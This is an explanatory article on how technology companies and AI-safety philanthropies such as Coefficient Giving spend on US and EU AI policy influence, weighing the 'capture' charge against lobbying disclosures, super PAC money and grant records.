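# Industry and safety-philanthropy spending on AI policy influence

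## What is the capture charge, and why did spending become part of the answer?

In the early 2020s, governments began to consider rules for advanced artificial intelligence, and people with a stake in those rules began spending money to influence them. Technology companies and their investors hire lobbyists, support friendly research groups and pay for election advertising. Some foundations and rich individuals also spend, because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The best-known safety donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to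 do the most good.

The capture charge is critics' claim that safety donors gained improper or outsized control over AI policy by funding the people who shape it, including think-tank researchers, fellows in congressional offices, and advocates. Defenders usually reply that industry spends far more on AI policy than safety donors do (the scale argument), and that journalists and politicians examine safety donors more closely than industry, relative to what each spends (the scrutiny argument). Most of the dispute concerns the United States.

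### What capture means

The charge draws on an economic argument made by Stigler in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), that industries often want regulation because the state has a power to coerce that private firms lack. Stigler reasoned that a cash subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it, so a rule that keeps new firms out is worth much more to an industry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938, and the limits that American states put on truck weights in the early 1930s. Trucks competed best with railroads over short distances, so railroads had most to gain from strict limits where their average haul was short. As he expected, Stigler found that limits were looser in states where rail hauls were long, and also where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good.

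Stigler concluded that, as a rule, the industry acquires regulation and runs it for its own benefit. Many readers now think he went too far, and an essay in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists that conclusion first among his article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article that made the idea famous.

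The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the Harvard Business School professor David Moss offer a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), where they complain that people diagnose capture far too readily. Their definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation, in law or in its application, consistently or repeatedly move away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An accuser must therefore show what the public interest required, and that the industry intended and caused repeated departures from it in its own favour. Under this definition, a lobbyist who wins one vote, or many votes for a policy that serves the public, has influence but has not achieved capture. Carpenter began with the same definition when a panel covered by The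 Regulatory Review asked how to tell capture from mere influence.

"The public interest" is hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining it by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Capture then means that special interests have moved policy away from a statute's purpose.

Carpenter and Moss also warn against treating a plausible story of capture as proof. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that regulated the railroads would eventually come to share their view. The letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of early capture. Carpenter and Moss make a similar complaint about the economist W. Kip Viscusi. He noticed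 that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust standard once they complied with it, and inferred that they liked the barrier it set for newcomers. Inertia, public support for the standard, or the number of places where a bill can be blocked in Washington would also explain their silence. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter add that capture is a matter of degree, so it is as fair to ask how much capture there is as whether there is any.

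The definition of capture does not fit safety donors as it stands, because a foundation is not a regulated industry. But Stigler also wrote of an industry "(or other group of like-minded people)" using the state for its purposes. People apply the word to AI policy in this wider sense, meaning that somebody repeatedly steers public policy away from the public interest and towards that of an organised group. The charge is harder to prove against a foundation than against a company, whose aims are roughly known. A foundation that works against catastrophes claims the public interest as its own aim, so a critic has to show either that the aim is mistaken or that it covers for another. Statutes are little help in judging the public interest here, because Congress had passed no general law on AI when the charge arose.

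### The Politico article of October 2023

The charge reached a wide audience through Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Its central finding was that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of "more than a dozen AI fellows" in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Politico said Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022 with an initial grant of nearly $3 million. The three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to have a licence to build advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars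 directly to researchers at think tanks.

The critics Politico quoted had different complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already doing, such as bias and the loss of privacy. Raji also feared that licensing would hurt competition. Only a few companies could cope with it, she said, and the likeliest beneficiaries, OpenAI and Anthropic, both had ties to Moskovitz and his foundation, Open Philanthropy. The foundation had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Two ethics specialists objected more narrowly. One said congressional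 fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, and the other wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows.

These complaints involve different culprits. If Raji is right about attention, a group of sincere people has pushed its own priorities ahead of everyone else's. If she is right about licensing, the beneficiaries are companies, which is much closer to what Stigler described. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive and argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden the richest developers and spare small ones. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, saying it looked like "picking winners", although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged it.

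Politico's reporters did not allege that anyone broke the law, and they explained that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay such salaries. They named no enacted rule that a fellow had written or changed, since hardly any rules had been enacted. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow had worked on the licensing plan. The most specific evidence of an attempt to steer policy concerned RAND, a think tank that received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for work on AI risk. That same month Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman answered that the document was not yet final and that funders had no say in RAND's conclusions.

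By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the article contained evidence of intent and action, but it did not establish whether policy had changed or whether the public was worse off as a result.

### The charge against Anthropic

Two years later, the accusation came from the White House. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied to a post by Clark on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quoted him as mainly blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. When Sacks repeated the claim in August 2026, Fortune (2026) described the alleged strategy as frightening the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, so that its smaller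 and open-source competitors drop out. This is almost the same as the barrier to entry Stigler described.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later the company's chief executive gave a fuller answer. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts every company with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them made no sense. The exemption does make SB 53 an odd barrier to newcomers, but Sacks was complaining about more than one law. He argued that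 a patchwork of differing state rules would slow the whole American industry in its race with China, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Gizmodo turned the accusation back on Sacks, remarking that he had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies yet worried only about regulatory capture by Anthropic.

Critics soon began to treat the company and the philanthropies as one group. Within days of Sacks's post, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" that used its influence in California to make law for the whole country. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion column for The Blaze written just after Anthropic's initial public offering, lists links like those Politico had listed: Moskovitz backed Anthropic early, and his philanthropy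 helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in newsrooms. Wilcox calls for scrutiny of these links but does not show that any of them changed a rule.

### The legal forms of the money

American law classifies political money by how it may be spent and to whom it must be disclosed, and both sides use most of the types.

*Lobbying.* Companies and groups that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports that state what they spent and on which subjects.

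Foundations make grants to think tanks, universities and fellowships such as Horizon's, mostly through charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. These charities can do a little lobbying but cannot campaign for candidates.

Advocacy nonprofits organised under section 501(c)(4) may lobby freely and do some campaigning without publicly naming their donors. Build American AI, which favours the industry's preferred federal rules, and Public First Action, which favours safeguards, are both 501(c)(4) groups.

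Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but they must name their donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). People worried about AI formed Guardrails Alliance, which runs both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), to oppose Leading the Future.

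Donors can combine the last two forms. When an advocacy nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name but not its donors, an arrangement that critics call dark money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs this way. None of that came from the group's one publicly known donor, Anthropic, which had barred the use of its $20 million gift to influence federal elections.

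Anthropic is hard to classify because it is one of the largest AI developers but funds advocacy for rules that much of its industry opposes. Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, treats Anthropic's gift as a move against the OpenAI-backed camp, whereas Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI as "Big AI".

### The scale argument and the scrutiny argument

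Spending became part of the debate within a week of Politico's article, when *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) retold its findings and added that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Lazzaro presented this as another reason to worry about money in politics, but defenders of the safety donors use similar comparisons to put concerns about those donors in proportion. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, had made part of that argument in the Politico article, where he said that government offices need their own experts partly so as not to be "overpowered by corporate lobbying".

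The strongest form of the scale argument is a dilemma. If money buys control of AI policy, the side with much more of it should have much more control, and a critic who fears capture should look first at the companies, whose profits depend on the rules. If it does not, the grants to think tanks and fellows prove little. The largest spending figure offered for the first possibility comes from Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns against the influence of big money on elections. It reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. It counts Anthropic as industry, so the total appears to include money from both camps. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, makes the point without numbers, saying AI companies "should be the subjects of regulation,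 rather than its author" (quoted in Chalfant 2026, *AI titans influencing regulation*). In the same piece, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI answers that rules written without the builders would be ignorant. Horizon's defenders also appeal to Washington's shortage of expertise, so the two sides justify their presence there in much the same way.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, made the bluntest recent version of the charge. He told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, that Congress and the president are in an odd position "because all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability" (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 21 October 2026). He was contrasting the companies' money with public opinion, which he said wants regulation, but the remark could easily be read as comparing industry with safety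 donors. "All" is also too strong. The same article notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, and a week earlier Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, had reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the year's elections. By then, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, were describing the safety super PACs as a major funding force.

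The scrutiny argument began as a smaller complaint. When Politico asked about Horizon, both Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other organisations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for technology fellows in Congress. Neither said how much more scrutiny Horizon received. In its strongest form, the argument is that Washington is so full of links between funders and officials that reporters find them wherever they look. If reporters look much harder at safety donors than at companies, per dollar spent, safety donors will get a worse reputation for the same conduct, and the number of articles about them will reflect only how much attention they received.

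Critics have a reason to look harder at foundations, because a company's interest is obvious, while a foundation-funded fellow in a Senate office may not look like anyone's representative. "It's all kind of hidden," Venkatasubramanian told Politico. He also compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had built in Washington, and said both followed the same playbook. Some of the scrutiny comes from people who watch both sides. Tim Stretton, who in 2023 called the funding of Horizon's fellows a conflict of interest, was speaking for POGO, the watchdog that published the tally of AI companies' lobbying three years later.

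## How much do technology companies and safety groups spend on lobbying?

POGO's tally, like nearly every published figure for AI lobbying, comes from the quarterly reports that the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires. A company or nonprofit with its own lobbyists reports its lobbying expenses, while a lobbying firm reports the income it received from each client. Each report gives one estimated total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The filer also lists the subjects, the bills, the chambers and agencies contacted and the lobbyists' names, but need not say how much of the money went to each subject. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Steinhauser signed that January, lists seven bills under science and technology, including the annual defence authorisation act, with no sum beside any of them.

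The missing breakdown matters a great deal for the largest companies, but hardly at all for groups that lobby only on AI. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft also lobby on digital taxes, trade, privacy, copyright and content moderation, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Apple lobbied on subjects including tariffs and bills that would make app stores check users' ages. Meta's total therefore covers all its lobbying in Washington, and nobody outside the company can work out how much of it concerned AI.

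Defence contractors' lobbying is even harder to classify. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, a reprint of an analysis by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, describes a Lockheed Martin report that listed AI on the same line as hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter. Anthropic's lobbying is easier to classify. In the third quarter of 2025 it covered the president's AI action plan, data centres, chip export controls and the government's standards body, almost all of which is AI policy in some sense.

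### Company by company since 2022

The five biggest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022, the figure Lazzaro cited. The companies now most closely associated with AI did little lobbying that year. OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023. Anthropic began lobbying in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies buy, resumed federal lobbying in December 2022 and spent about $600,000 on it by the end of 2023.

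Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* has the fullest company figures for 2025. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics. It lists each company's spending and the change from 2024, so the 2024 figures can be calculated. The table also includes 2026 figures that journalists took from the quarterly reports.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
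|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.3 | 26.3 | 19.0 (January to September) |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 (January to June, Google only) |
| Microsoft | 10.3 | 10.1 | about 5 (January to June) |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | 10.4 | 8.3 | |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 (April to September) |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 (January to September) |
| Anthropic | at most 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.6 (January to September) |

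The 2024 figure for Anthropic is an upper bound. The company spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, and the Examiner reports that its spending had risen every quarter until then, so it spent at most four times that amount in 2024. Amazon and Apple are missing because Issue One left them out. Amazon spent $4.4 million in each of the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Apple spent $2.5 million in the third quarter of 2025 and a record $3.1 million a year later.

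The five companies in Lazzaro's figure have not increased their spending much. Together they spent $18.3 million in the third quarter of 2025, or about $73 million at an annual rate, which is 6% more than in 2022 before inflation. Meta set a record in 2025. But Google and Microsoft spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. These companies already lobbied heavily before ChatGPT existed, and they have presumably moved some of their existing staff onto AI.

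Most of the growth is at Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia's spending rose almost eightfold between 2024 and 2025, while it was trying to persuade the government to let it sell advanced chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia had lost an estimated $50 billion in sales to the export ban, ten thousand times its lobbying budget for the year. Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from $360,000 at the start of 2025 to $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026. These sums are still small compared with Meta's. Anthropic spent less in the first nine months of 2026 than the $5.9 million that Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported for Meta in the third quarter alone.

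Some of this money went to lobbying on issues other than the rules at the centre of the capture charge. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) links the jump in Anthropic's lobbying spending in early 2026 to its dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces may use its models. The subjects the company raised with lawmakers included defence procurement and "acceptable use policy". In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic, which forced it to take models offline, and the company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying that quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company in that position would hire lobbyists whatever it thought about AI safety. The industry also lobbies for government support. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said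 the lobbying had been as much about deterring regulation as about winning "an affirmative government industrial policy", according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

### Why the totals for 2025 differ

Issue One puts technology lobbying in 2025 at $71 million, David Moore of the investigative news site Sludge puts it at more than $105 million, and a Bloomberg headline puts it at $109 million. The totals differ mostly because they include different companies.

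Issue One counted eight companies: Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap and X. It did not include Amazon, Apple or Anthropic. If Amazon and Apple spent all year at their third-quarter rate, they spent about $17.6 million and $10 million respectively. Adding these amounts and Anthropic's $3.1 million brings the total for eleven companies to about $102 million. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) gives a similar figure for eleven companies it does not name. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) covers the biggest technology companies generally, and one more company of Oracle's size would account for the difference between $102 million and $109 million. Oracle spent $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

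So the totals are compatible, but comparing totals from different lists can create a false trend. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports $20 million for the first quarter of 2026, covering eleven companies and their trade associations. At that rate, the annual total would be $80 million, but the apparent rise from $71 million may only reflect the difference between the lists.

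None of the three figures is a total for AI lobbying. Counting only OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, to exclude the large companies' lobbying on other subjects, gives $11 million for 2025. Counting all of the large companies' lobbying gives nearly ten times as much. The leading technology companies' spending on AI policy lies somewhere between, and two organisations have tried to narrow the range by searching the text of the lobbying reports.

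### Two attempts to isolate AI

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* adds up the client fees that lobbying firms listed on reports that mention AI. The total was almost $130 million for 2025 and nearly $300 million since the start of 2023. In the last quarter of 2025, the firms earned $37.2 million, 38% more than a year earlier.

This method both overcounts and undercounts. A client that pays a firm $100,000 to lobby on taxes, trade and AI adds the whole $100,000, because the firm does not have to split its fee by issue. The search terms also include "big data", "robotics", "GPU" and "internet of things", so some of the money has little to do with rules for AI. But Bloomberg Government left out what companies spend on their own lobbyists, which can be most of a company's lobbying budget. By its count, the venture capital firm Andreessen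 Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, but Axios found that the firm had spent $1.3 million in the third quarter alone. The count also leaves out unregistered advice. Bloomberg's reporters describe a defence company that takes advice on its AI message from a lobbying firm that is not registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

The $130 million also includes spending by some of the AI industry's opponents, so defenders of safety donors can't accurately cite it as what the industry spends. The recording industry, for example, wants to protect its copyrights from AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid them more than Apple or Anthropic did.

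The $130 million also cannot be added to the $109 million, because a company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include fees paid to outside firms in its expenses. Adding the two would count much of the same money twice.

The other attempt counts lobbyists. For *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the House's lobbying records from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. The number of lobbyists who reported working on at least one of these rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, or from 11% to 26% of all federal lobbyists. Nine in ten of those counted in 2025 had mentioned AI itself.

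Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairs. A lobbyist with five clients who care about AI counts five times. The number of pairs rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, when companies or their trade associations were the client in 5,016 of them, or 82%. Moore gives 6,110 as the number of lobbyists, which overstates the headcount by about 70%. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

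The counts are a good record of how widely AI lobbying has spread but a poor measure of effort, because someone who mentions AI in one report all year counts as much as someone who works on nothing else. The American Hospital Association and Walmart each have 28 lobbyists in the table of top employers, the same as Nvidia. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of federal lobbyists grew by about 1,000 while the number working on AI grew by more than 2,200, so much of the rise probably comes from existing lobbyists who added AI to their list of issues. The search also misses companies that write "energy infrastructure" when they mean data centres, and pressure on the federal energy regulator that falls outside the lobbying rules.

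OpenSecrets also searched the lobbying reports and found 774 organisations lobbying on AI in 2025, while Public Citizen counted more than 1,000. Public Citizen's wider search terms may explain the difference. Both found that the number rose sharply in 2023 after some flat years. Because they agree on this trend, it is more believable than either total.

The 82% corporate share should be read with the same caution as Bloomberg Government's total. It includes Netflix and the drug companies' trade association, and no one has shown that its members all want the same law. The other 18% includes unions, universities and advocacy groups, and groups worried about catastrophic risk must be a small part of it.

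### POGO's $7.5 million

POGO reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second. Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, listed lower figures from the companies' own reports, with $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a total of $5.79 million. It attributed the difference to accounting methods.

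Filers can choose among three definitions of lobbying. Method A uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definition. Method B uses section 6033(b)(8) of the tax code, which is for nonprofits, and Method C uses section 162(e), which sets out the lobbying costs that a business may not deduct from its taxable income. These definitions cover different activities. For example, the tax rule for businesses includes lobbying of state legislatures, but the Disclosure Act does not. According to Infobae, Nvidia used a tax-code definition, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the Act's. ProPublica also warns users of its lobbying database that some organisations' totals include state lobbying or other legal work. Nvidia's $40,000 lead over Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that it spent more on the same activities.

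The choice of accounting method cannot explain the missing $1.7 million, because the three figures have the same sum whichever definition each one uses. Double counting seems to me a more likely explanation for POGO's total, since adding the outside firms' income to the companies' own expenses counts the same fees twice.

 

Several figures fit that explanation. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and OpenAI paid them $330,000, according to an article that the lobbying firm Mehlman Consulting republished. The gap also stays the same from one quarter to the next, as it would if the companies were paying steady retainers. For the second quarter, POGO's growth rate implies a total of about $6.1 million, and the companies' own reports came to about $4.4 million, counting the $1.25 million that *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*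 (2026) gives for Nvidia, so the gap was again $1.7 million. Nvidia's 2025 totals differ in a similar way, with $6 million in Infobae's account and $4.95 million in Issue One's.

This is an inference, and the known fees for Anthropic and OpenAI account for only about half of the gap. If it is right, POGO's total of about $37 million for the three companies since the start of 2024 is also too high, and their own reports would add up to somewhat less than $30 million. Spending trended upward either way, and the rise between the second and third quarters was steeper in the companies' own figures, at about 31%.

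### What safety groups spend

Groups that want stronger safeguards against severe AI risks file the same lobbying reports as companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit in San Francisco, has been registered to lobby since September 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy nonprofit in Washington, has been registered since March 2024, and reports were still being filed on its behalf with the U.S. Senate in July 2026. The Alliance for Secure AI Action had three lobbyists at the end of 2025, one of whom had worked for two Democratic senators and the Department of Homeland Security.

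The Center for AI Policy lobbied on catastrophic risks with a staff of three and no outside firm. It spent $77,591 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. Anthropic spent $1.28 million in the same six months, more than eight times as much.

Other advocacy groups spend similar amounts. OpenSecrets found that organisations concerned with AI governance and civil rights typically spend in the low six figures a year or less. Some spend more, such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which spent $1.8 million in 2025, but that covered all the issues it lobbied on, not just AI. Its concern with biased algorithms is also closer to the priorities of Raji and Venkatasubramanian than to those of safety donors.

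Any total for the safety groups is therefore an estimate. If ten of them each spent $300,000 in 2025, about what the Center for AI Policy was on course to spend, their total would be $3 million. Issue One's eight companies spent 24 times as much, and the companies in Bloomberg's $109 million spent 36 times as much. If the safety groups spent twice the assumed amount, these ratios would halve. The choice of companies changes the ratio even more, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent less than four times the assumed $3 million, and that counts Anthropic as industry.

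The higher ratios overstate industry's lead because they include all of Google's or Meta's lobbying, while the safety groups lobby on little except AI. The lowest ratio understates the lead by counting no AI lobbying from the largest companies. Industry spends more on any of these measures, but the data do not support a precise multiple.

The political scientist Lee Drutman found in *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015) that corporations and their associations spent $34 on lobbying for every dollar spent by unions and public-interest groups. His ratio covers all of federal policy and a much wider set of public-interest groups, so it is only a rough guide, but the widest estimate for AI is about the same. If the companies' lead in AI lobbying is close to the norm in Washington, what critics noticed in 2023 was probably unusual for some reason other than a reversal of the usual spending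 balance.

Lobbying is also the type of spending where safety donors should be expected to look weakest, since the charities they mostly fund may do little of it. Defending these donors by comparing lobbying budgets alone relies on spending that their legal form discourages, and it doesn't address the complaint in Politico's article, which was about grants and salaries.

### Brussels

Organisations that lobby European Union institutions declare their budgets yearly in a public Transparency Register, rather than quarterly as in the United States. They usually give a range and do not divide the budget by subject. Two campaign groups critical of corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, add up the entries for the digital industry every few years. In October 2025 they put the total at €151 million a year from 733 companies and associations, up from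 €113 million in 2023. Meta had the largest budget, about €10 million.

The EU's AI Act became law between those two counts, but so did other laws the industry cares about, and companies were also lobbying on the enforcement of earlier laws on competition and online content. The increase of a third therefore covers lobbying on all digital policy, not just AI. In absolute terms, spending rose much faster than it did among the five largest companies in Washington, but the two figures cannot be compared directly because the European count includes hundreds of smaller firms.

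## How much have safety donors and companies paid for think tanks, fellowships and staff?

Grants and salaries almost never appear in lobbying reports, so other records have to be used, and these depend on who pays. An American private foundation must list every grant it makes in a public tax return. A company that supports a think tank from its ordinary budget has no such duty, and its tax return is confidential. Rich individuals can also keep their names off the record by using a donor-advised fund, an account at a large charity. The donor recommends where the money should go, and the grant is listed under the charity's name. Outsiders can therefore add up much of what safety donors gave, but can find only examples of what companies gave.

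### Coefficient Giving's grants for AI policy

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including malaria vaccines and farm animal welfare. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its grants for technical AI safety, or research on making AI systems behave as intended, at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The letter gives no comparable figure for AI policy and governance, so an estimate has to start from individual grants and depends on how one classifies them.

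The table below counts a grant as policy if Coefficient Giving made it for work on AI policy or governance, or as general support for a group that works mainly on those subjects. A grant counts as mixed if it also pays for something else, such as biosecurity, technical research or journalism. The table counts each grant at its full value in the year it was awarded.

| Millions of dollars | Policy grants only | With mixed grants | Grants counted (mixed ones in italics) |
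|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.1 | 8.1 | CNAS 5.1, *Horizon about 3* |
| 2023 | 8.5 | 20.3 | RAND 5.5, GovAI 3.0, *Horizon 11.8* |
| 2024 | 6.5 | 6.5 | GovAI 3.5, Americans for Responsible Innovation 3.0 |
| 2025 | at least 5.4 | at least 9.8 | GovAI 3.4, CNAS and an Oxford institute over 1 each, *ERA 2.3, Global Shield and Tarbell over 1 each* |

These figures are minimums because they include only grants whose size or minimum size is known. They also depend heavily on which grants are classified as AI policy. Horizon trains fellows in biotechnology as well as AI, and counting it as AI policy more than doubles the 2023 total.

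The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington, won its grant in July 2022. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists it as $5,149,398 over three years on its web page *Center for a New American Security*. Spreading the grant evenly would cut the 2022 policy total to $1.7 million and add $1.7 million to each of the next two years, so the apparent fall between 2023 and 2025 is a poor guide to what the think tanks had to spend.

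The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford University, has received money almost continuously. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists $3 million in 2023, $2.5 million and then another $1 million in 2024, and, in February 2025, $441,613 for building up the field. Good Ventures also describes two general-support grants totalling $2,995,207. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI*, an entry in an independent database of grants, dates those two to February 2025 and files them under "Global Catastrophic Risks" rather than AI, although Good Ventures puts them in its AI focus area. A count of only the database's AI-labelled grants would miss $3 million of GovAI's $3.4 million for 2025.

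Fellowships are also hard to identify from the labels. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* lists, under capacity building, a 2025 grant of about $2.3 million for two research fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance. Whether that is policy spending depends on what the fellows went on to study. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two other grants, together worth $1,167,513, to the Safe AI Forum for "its work on AI policy". The table omits them because their award year is unclear, but they would not change any year's total by much.

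The omissions at RAND are larger. Politico's reporters later put RAND's 2023 grants from Open Philanthropy at more than $15 million, for AI and biosecurity together, which would bring the wider total for that year to about $30 million. The table starts in 2022, so it also omits the biggest grant to an AI policy think tank, the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET advised Congress and federal agencies on AI throughout the years that the table covers, so the total understates how much the foundation did to build up Washington's supply of AI experts.

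*AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated survey of donors, adds up the public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds in 2025 and gets about $400 million for AI safety of every kind. Subtracting the $157 million for technical work leaves a maximum of about $243 million for policy. Much of that cannot have gone to policy, because Coefficient Giving also pays for general training. It gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, and nearly $40 million to MATS, a research fellowship, although the $157 million may already include the MATS money.

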